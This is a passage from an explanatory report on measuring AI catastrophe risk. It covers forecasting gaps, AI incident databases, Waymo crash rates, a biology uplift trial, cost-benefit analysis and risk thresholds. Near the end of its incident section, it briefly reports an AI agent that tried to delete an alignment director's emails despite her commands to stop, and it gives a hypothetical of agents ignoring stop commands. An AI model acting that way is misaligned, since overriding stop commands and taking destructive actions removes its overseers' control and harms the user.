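This answers the claim that forecasters have no basis for their estimates. It works less well for producing a number, because the precedents don't determine the probabilities. One analyst might put the three parts at 80%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 8%. Another might note that engineers usually fix faulty systems and that most species survive contact with humans, and choose 50%, 10% and 2%, which multiply to 0.1%. Both used precedents, but their results differ by a factor of 80. The parts also depend on one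 another, as in the earlier example of loss of control.

Tokson's use of the AI Impacts survey shows how easily a citation can omit the wording of a survey question. He writes that a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the question, and only the question about losing control produced a majority.

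Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against relying on any particular figure. Nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.4%, so a policy that is sensible at one and absurd at the other is poorly justified. But it doesn't follow that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, as they conclude. They also say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is another judgement about probabilities that nobody can check. Tokson recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad when a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but deciding what is nontrivial also requires at least a rough probability.

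Both sides therefore need some estimate, though perhaps only a rough one. A government could ask whether a policy would still make sense if the risk were ten times higher or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effects on the economy, because people can check them and learn which forecasters to trust.

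### Definitions or facts?

The tournament helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement because everyone answered the same questions, with the same outcome, cause and deadline. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Most of this eightfold gap must therefore come from different beliefs about the world. By comparison, the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe is about 200 times higher by 2100 than by 2030, a difference due to the deadline alone.

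Some of the factual disagreement is about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants said how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AI that could fully replace human labour existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it remained even when both groups assumed the same technology. (The follow-up question asked about extinction without specifying that AI caused it, so the comparison isn't exact.)

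*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%.

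The gap of more than 150-fold between the two groups almost disappears on the broader question, even though neither group had changed its mind about this century. A vague question, such as whether AI poses "a serious risk to humanity", could hide their disagreement in the same way. Both groups could answer yes, the sceptics because they expect harm over many centuries and the concerned group because they expect it within decades.

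Evidence that could settle the dispute may take a long time to appear. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. In the earlier tournament, the people most and least worried about AI also agreed to a surprising extent about what would happen in the short run. If both groups expect much the same events over the next few years, those events will do little to show which group is right about 2100.

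## What can incident records and trials show about the size of a risk?

It may be decades before forecasts of AI catastrophe can be checked, but some evidence about harm from AI already exists. People record incidents in which AI has hurt someone, and researchers run trials to measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous. Incident records cover real harm but seldom show how much AI use led to it. A trial measures the effect of using AI directly, but only for the people, tasks and models it includes.

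### Two ways of counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They also require a specific event, so a paper about a theoretical attack doesn't qualify. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

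The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that separates AI incidents from hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *AI incident* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a violation of rights or a disruption of critical infrastructure. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. When a hospital's AI recommends a fatal dose, the event is an incident if the patient receives the dose and a hazard if a nurse notices in time. Guide 51 uses "hazard" more broadly, for any potential source of harm.

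The AI Incident Database and the OECD report very different totals. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, while the OECD's count reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The numbering on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page had reached at least 1783.

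One reason is that the OECD's total includes hazards, a term its software applies broadly. For example, an entry for 2 December 2026 records that Elon Musk warned of human extinction. Atherton and McGregor's guide normally excludes forecasts and speculation.

The OECD also automates the work. Its monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If a robot injures someone in May, the victim sues in August and the company settles the next year, the monitor could show three incidents, while editors of the AI Incident Database would attach all the reports to one.

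Because people compile the AI Incident Database, its count depends on where they look. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the cluster came from a deliberate search of Kosovo's local media and doesn't show how often harm occurs there. Editors also add older incidents as they find them, so the totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

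Both records mainly contain harms that became public. Atherton and McGregor expect them to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to miss harms inside private organisations.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of reported incidents depends on three quantities:

Reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people hold one billion conversations with an AI assistant in its first year and three billion in its second, while reported incidents double from 100 to 200. The rate falls by a third, from 100 to about 67 reported incidents per billion conversations, because use has tripled. (The figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

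That calculation assumes that people report the same share of harms in both years. If they don't, the true rate could have fallen further or even risen:

| Share of harms reported | Actual harms | Harms per billion conversations | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 1,000, then 2,000 | 1,000, then 667 | Down by a third |
| 10%, then 20% | 1,000, then 1,000 | 1,000, then 333 | Down by two thirds |
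| 10%, then 5% | 1,000, then 4,000 | 1,000, then 1,333 | Up by a third |

Even in the first row, where the rate falls, twice as many people are harmed in the second year.

Santoro (2026) says in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance is the lack of data on how much AI is used. The AI Incident Database's incident count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but without that data nobody can tell whether AI became more or less dangerous to use.

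The OECD partly addresses this by comparing incidents with all AI-related news events. In a January 2026 presentation, it said reported incidents were rising but their share of AI-related events was stable. On the monitor's website, it now says the share has fallen. The share helps show whether reported incidents are rising only because AI is in the news more, but it doesn't measure risk. If newspapers wrote twice as much about AI companies' profits, the share would fall even though the risk hadn't changed.

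Other substitutes for usage data are also rough. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the use of deepfake software from the "stars" that people gave eight popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of a star every 24 months. However, one criminal could make thousands of fake videos with one of these programs. The researchers concluded that current incident reporting can't give exact probabilities. They propose that experts use the data to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", as health agencies do in an epidemic. A phase could help a government decide when to investigate, but it can't be used to calculate expected harm.

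Even with perfect records, someone has to choose what to count as one use, which is the same problem as choosing the event in a probability. Santoro gives three options for AI in healthcare. Suppose AI contributes to harming ten patients at a hospital in a year:

| Unit of use | Number in a year | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each output of an AI system | 2,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Each clinical decision that AI informs | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
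| Each patient visit that involves AI | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The second seems most useful for judging whether AI improves care, because it covers the decisions where AI could change a patient's treatment. But most hospitals' records don't identify those decisions. Even if they did, a hospital would need to compare them with similar decisions made without AI to learn whether AI caused the harm.

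### Crashes per mile

For self-driving cars, companies can count both the crashes and the miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
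|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require and published the data so that others can repeat the work. The figure for serious crashes is the least certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The true reduction could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%.

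Waymo compares its cars with local human drivers, and this choice affects the result. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local human rate but would be only 66% below the Phoenix rate. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

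A mismatch of units can cause a larger error. In 2022, American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts crashed vehicles both for its own cars and for human drivers. Comparing its crashed vehicles with the national number of crashes would overstate the danger of its cars relative to human drivers by a factor of nearly 1.8.

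The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, which makes sense for estimating how robotaxis change a city's overall safety. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxis or sober drivers.

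*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. Those figures imply that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, a difference too small for the age of Waymo's cars alone to explain its better record.

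Crash rates leave out some harm. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A delay like that could cause a death without raising the crash rate.

### What mandatory reporting has produced

Mandatory reporting has been most useful for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and federal regulators require operators across the country to report even crashes with minor damage. These reports show how incomplete news coverage can be. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. After comparing these with California's mandatory reports, they concluded that statistical models based on news reports were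 not enough to determine the risk.

Even the federal crash reports don't always yield a crash rate, because they cover every operator but only some operators publish their mileage, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The study therefore compares the mix of crash types. This comparison can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, but it can't show which of the two crash more often.

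Outside road traffic, mandatory reporting has so far produced little data that anyone could use to calculate a rate. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026, but the state doesn't have to publish its first annual summary until 2027. The law doesn't require these reports to include how much people use the model. In April, Santoro expected the EU's incident reporting rules to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Santoro also found that no major regulator had a method for converting counts of harm from AI in healthcare into rates.

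Countries may also count different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an "incident" is, and its own working definition includes near misses. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD wrote its definitions to give regulators a shared point of reference but deliberately left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

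### What a trial measures

In a trial, researchers know how many people attempted a task, so they can calculate a success rate. They can also measure a baseline by randomly choosing who gets AI. Hong and colleagues did this in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, who worked in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The novices received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models had their safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

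The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were less helpful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

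The trial also tested a forecast. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the main tasks. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been right that AI roughly doubles the success rate, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's confidence interval.

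These results apply to models from mid-2025. The researchers published them in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers have released much stronger models since. Any trial that takes months to run and analyse will have the same problem.

The results may not apply to other users either. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although images could have helped with laboratory work. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice more of the models' mistakes.

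A real attack would differ from the trial in ways that could make success more or less likely. Participants could not study outside the sessions or ask other people for help, while an attacker might work for a year with a team. But an attacker would need a laboratory and materials, and would have to combine all the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

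### Harms with no record

Neither incident records nor trials can directly measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Nobody could ethically run a trial that might start a pandemic, and a few years without one provide little evidence of how likely one is. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 2% a year and another at 0.02%. The first estimate implies a 92% chance of four years without one, and the second implies a 99.9% chance. Four years without one would therefore barely favour the second estimate, although the two differ by a factor of 100.

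Analysts can still use trials and incident records to correct parts of a risk model. Suppose a model assumes that 100 novices a year attempt the laboratory stage of an attack with AI and that 27% succeed, as the forecasters predicted. The trial's results suggest a success rate of at most about 13%. For similar novices and AI models, the analyst should therefore cut the model's expected successes and deaths by at least half. The trial provides no evidence about whether 100 is the right number of attempts.

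A single incident can disprove an assumption that something never happens, even if nobody knows how often the system is used. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite her commands to stop. If the report is accurate, a risk model that assumes agents always obey such commands is wrong.

Near misses help in estimating the risk of disasters because they happen more often. Suppose a risk model assumes that an agent ignores a stop command once in a million tasks and that one in 100 of these failures causes serious harm. Ten million tasks should then produce an average of ten failures and 0.1 serious harms. If the company running the agent records 50 failures, the estimate should rise to 0.5 serious harms, even if none has happened yet. This works only if the company records every failure and the one-in-100 figure is about right,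 but that figure is a guess for a kind of harm that has never occurred.

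## How do differing definitions change cost-benefit analysis and policy?

Governments have to decide on AI safety measures before anyone can estimate the risk well. Many of them use *cost-benefit analysis*, in which analysts put a money value on everything a measure would achieve and compare the total with its cost. The main benefit of a safety measure is the harm it prevents, so the result depends on which harms the analysts count. (The figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

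### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies compare dollars with deaths by looking at how much people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *value of a statistical life* is then $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or observe their behavior, such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. American agencies mostly use wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, so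 analysts can more than double a safety measure's estimated benefit without leaving the official range.

The figure applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and would probably not accept $10 million to die.

### How much risk must a measure remove?

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how much a measure lowers the risk, and for most AI safety measures nobody has a reliable one. *Break-even analysis* starts from the cost instead and asks how large the reduction would have to be:

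Required reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied this logic to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which the research organisation RAND published in October 2025. They examined what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The scenarios' costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to Jackson's later paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

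The same logic applies to choosing between prevention and preparation. Suppose an AI failure that would shut down a country's payment systems has a 20% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A prevention measure that costs $200 million a year breaks even if it cuts the probability from 20% to 16%. Backup systems at the same price break even if they cut the damage from $5 billion to $4 billion. The backups would also help if a storm or an ordinary software fault caused the shutdown, so they might be the better purchase even if both measures reduced the AI risk equally.

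Break-even analysis still needs a value for the harm. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. That would give analysts better figures for the damage, but they would still have to judge separately whether a measure could lower the probability of harm enough to justify its cost.

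### One measure, six definitions

The table shows what a measure costing $10 billion a year must achieve to justify its cost if analysts value each life at $10 million and count only the deaths in one kind of event.

| Harm counted | Deaths | Value of preventing one event | What the measure must do to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the minimum under California's SB 53 | 50 | $500 million | Prevent 20 events a year |
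| A larger disaster | 1,000 | $10 billion | Prevent one event a year |
| OpenAI's "severe harm", if "thousands" means 2,000 | 2,000 | $20 billion | Prevent one event every two years |
| One in ten Americans dies | 33 million | $330 trillion | Lower the yearly probability by 30 in a million |
| All Americans die | 330 million | $3.3 quadrillion | Lower the yearly probability by 3 in a million |
| Everyone on Earth dies | 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | Lower the yearly probability by about 1 in 8 million |

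The last two rows could describe the same event. The required reduction falls by a factor of 24 when the analysts count foreigners as well as Americans and value every life equally.

The measure has to save an average of 1,000 lives a year in every row, but the rows differ in what evidence could show whether it does. If 25 events a year each killed 50 people, and the number of events fell to five a year after the measure took effect, officials would see the difference. Nobody could observe a fall of 3 in a million in the yearly chance that all Americans die, so the case for the measure would have to rest on risk models and expert judgement.

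Forecasts can at least show whether the required reduction is plausible. The 2022 tournament gave probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2030 and by 2100. If we spread each one evenly over the years it covers, the measure would have to remove the following share of the risk:

| Forecast of extinction from AI | Average probability per year | Share the measure must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.1 in a million | More than all of it |
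| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 49 in a million | 6% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 25 in a million | 12% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 385 in a million | 0.8% |

Under the superforecasters' forecast for 2030, the measure would cost more than its benefits are worth even if it eliminated the risk entirely, but under their forecast for 2100, it would pay for itself by removing 6% of the risk. The choice of deadline therefore largely decides the result, even when the analyst doesn't explain it.

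The baseline can also reverse the result. Suppose criminals use American AI models to cause two disasters a year, each killing 1,000 people, and the measure would stop them from using those models. If they had no alternative, the measure would prevent $20 billion of harm a year, twice its cost. But if three quarters of the disasters would still happen because the criminals would switch to foreign models, it would prevent only $5 billion, half its cost. The right comparison for this decision is between the world with the measure, including any switching, and the world without it.

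### The case for spending on catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Each American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

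They then consider a set of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. With a world population under nine billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
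2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies value future benefits less than immediate ones. If all the benefit comes after ten years, reducing its value by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

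Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation breaks even if the package reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points, one thirtieth of the risk they estimate. Someone who thinks the total risk is less than 0.06% per decade would reject the package however well it worked. The result also depends on how lives are valued. Health economists often value years of healthy life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per healthy year, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that Shulman and Thornley criticise as outdated, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail the cautious test.

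They also defend the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, which gives a starting risk of about 1% a year. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering that risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. This argument is more convincing because it relies on an observed frequency, but AI has no comparable record of large disasters.

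In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output (GDP) per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at over $310 billion a year, nearly eight times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole package.

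A 1% risk of death is 100 times the size of the risks that agencies typically use to find the value of a life. Few people could pay $100,000 to avoid it, so multiplying the risk by the value of a life probably overstates what they would give up. Whether the spending would work is a larger uncertainty, because a large risk justifies large spending only if the money can reduce it.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

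Bostrom and Ord define existential risk to include the loss of humanity's whole future. Suppose an analyst expects ten trillion people to live in that future and values each life at $10 million. A $10 billion measure then breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten billion. No evidence could rule out an effect that small, so almost any project that someone claims would reduce extinction risk would pass a cost-benefit test and outrank hospitals and road safety. Critics of expected-value reasoning take this as a sign that the method is flawed.

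Shulman and Thornley accept a version of this objection. They say an argument based on the overwhelming value of future generations "overshoots", because it would lead governments to impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and voters would not support such a government for long.

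Their solution is to count what living citizens would pay to protect themselves, which limits the value placed on preventing any catastrophe. With 330 million lives at $10 million each, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk is worth only $3,300. They argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on future generations, and that people who care about the distant future can try to persuade others to pay for more. This is a good answer for a democratic government, but it does not show that future people matter less. A philosopher who thinks they matter equally would say that the government is leaving out most of the harm.

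Another reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Jones's example uses 1%, and Shulman and Thornley estimate nearly 2% per decade for their three dangers together. A 1% chance is well within the range that people insure against. But the objection may still apply to the effect of a measure, which may change a 1% risk by only a few in a million. The measure may even raise the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do. If a measure is as likely to raise the probability by 3 in a million as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake.

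A government could instead ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million a year. But people can divide a risk into smaller ones. If 1,000 separate projects each had a 0.9 in a million chance of causing the same disaster in a year, the government would ignore all of them, although their combined chance would be about 1 in 1,100. A cutoff therefore makes sense only for the total risk from a whole class of activities.

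### Counting what AI is good for

Safety measures can also delay or prevent benefits. If the $10 billion measure delayed medical AI that would have saved 2,000 lives a year, those lives would add $20 billion to its cost. It would then have to prevent three disasters a year that each kill 1,000 people, or take 9 in a million, rather than 3 in a million, off the yearly chance that all Americans die. If it delayed no benefits and also stopped $4 billion of ordinary fraud a year, it would need to prevent only six such disasters a decade. IFP, an American think tank, therefore looks for policies on automated AI research that would be useful even if the risks prove unlikely.

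The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for judging excessive state and local AI regulation by its opportunity cost, meaning the value of what people give up because of it. *Radical Optionality* (2026) uses nuclear power to show why this worry is understandable. Strict rules arguably made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that it could have prevented. An analysis limited to reactor accidents would have left out those deaths.

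Official estimates often cover only costs or only benefits. AEI, a free-market think tank, uses California's impact assessment of its rules on risk assessments and automated decisions as a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost elsewhere. Judging whether the rules are worthwhile also requires an estimate of the harm they prevent.

Jackson applies the same accounting to AI itself and argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $300 billion to incidents, while a slower country gains $400 billion and loses $100 billion. The slower country is $100 billion a year better off. He notes that his scenarios leave out how benefits and costs are distributed. A net gain of $300 billion could include large losses for people who never use AI.

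A cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation should include the benefits forgone because of it, but these are often as speculative as the harms. An analyst who counts every cure that AI might discover, but only harms that have already happened, will nearly always find that the costs of regulation exceed its benefits. A fair analysis would either include forecasts of both benefits and harms or exclude both.

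### Limits on risk

Instead of comparing costs and benefits each time, a regulator can set a *risk threshold*, a level of risk above which an activity needs more safeguards before it can go ahead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces such thresholds to American nuclear researchers in the Cold War, and criticises the use of a supposed AI arms race with China to justify abandoning them.

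*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, collects examples from several industries:

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power, upper limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; anything higher is unacceptable |
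| British nuclear power, lower limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million per plant-year; anything lower is broadly acceptable |

The two limits use different units and cover different outcomes, so the aviation limit is not necessarily thousands of times stricter, even though its number is thousands of times smaller. The aviation limit counts failures of a plane, while the other counts deaths. A plane that flew 3,000 hours a year exactly at the aviation limit would have a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 of these planes would have about a 3% chance of at least one.

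Between the two nuclear limits, British operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a $15 million safeguard that saves one statistical life worth $10 million. The operator might still have to install it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit would hardly count as grossly disproportionate.

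Many regulators set one limit for the risk to each individual and another for events that kill many people at once. Under an individual limit alone, 330 separate accidental deaths a year would count the same as a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all Americans die together, because each American's risk is the same in both cases.

Countries and industries disagree far more about the limits for large events. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly chance of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat anything above one in a billion as unacceptable. A regulator who wants to copy an existing limit for AI can therefore find precedents that differ by a factor of 1,000.

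Koessler and her co-authors advise using risk estimates mainly to help set AI capability thresholds, so companies must define a risk threshold first. In the earlier example of hospital networks, a limit of 0.07 extra shutdowns a year would put the capability threshold at 25 successful break-ins out of 50. The company would choose 25 because of the risk limit, but evaluators would only have to count break-ins.

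Besides the shortage of past incidents, Koessler and her co-authors have several reasons for not letting risk estimates decide on their own:

- Estimates can miss rare disasters and dangers that nobody has thought of.
- Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points.
- A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.
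- People disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the environment, and about how cautious to be when the uncertainty is large.

So an estimate above the limit might trigger more tests or a report to the board or the regulator, without automatically stopping a release. They still see advantages in stating a limit. A company that sets one in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Limits in the same unit also let a company compare different dangers. Without them, it might spend heavily to prevent one expected death from cyberattacks while accepting ten from biological weapons.

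Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* likewise argues that there is no agreed tolerance for AI risk and that finding one requires democratic debate. The value of a statistical life cannot replace that debate, because it measures what people would pay to avoid a risk, not whether a company may impose it on them.

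### One model or the whole industry

The effect of a risk limit depends on how much activity it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

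For AI, suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the risks are independent, the total grows with the number of models:

| Models in use, all at the limit | Chance of at least one catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 2% |

In the last row, every developer would obey the rule, but the country would still face a catastrophe about once every 50 years. A company could also avoid a per-model limit by splitting one risky service between two models.

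A limit for the whole industry avoids this, but a regulator has to divide it among the models. If the total risk may not exceed 1 in 10,000 and there are ten equally risky models, each gets 1 in 100,000. If an eleventh is developed, the regulator must either tighten the limit for the first ten or block the new one. Equal shares favour developers whose models have few users, while shares based on use favour the largest companies.

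Adding up the marginal risks of individual models doesn't give the industry's total risk when criminals can switch between similar models, because each marginal risk may be tiny even though the total is large. A regulator would need both an overall risk limit and a common set of safeguards, since strengthening one model's safeguards would mostly send criminals to another model.

The period over which harm is counted matters in the same way. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit on harm within a year of release could miss such an attack.

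### What a definition leaves out

Legal definitions affect policy even when nobody calculates a risk, because they determine which systems the law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but not the American one, regardless of its capabilities. Koessler and her colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, but useful as a first filter because regulators can measure it early.

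The classification determines the developer's duties. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. An AI system used for hiring brings different duties because of its purpose. These severity-first rules can require expensive safeguards without any estimate of how likely the harm is, so the cost per life saved may vary widely between categories.

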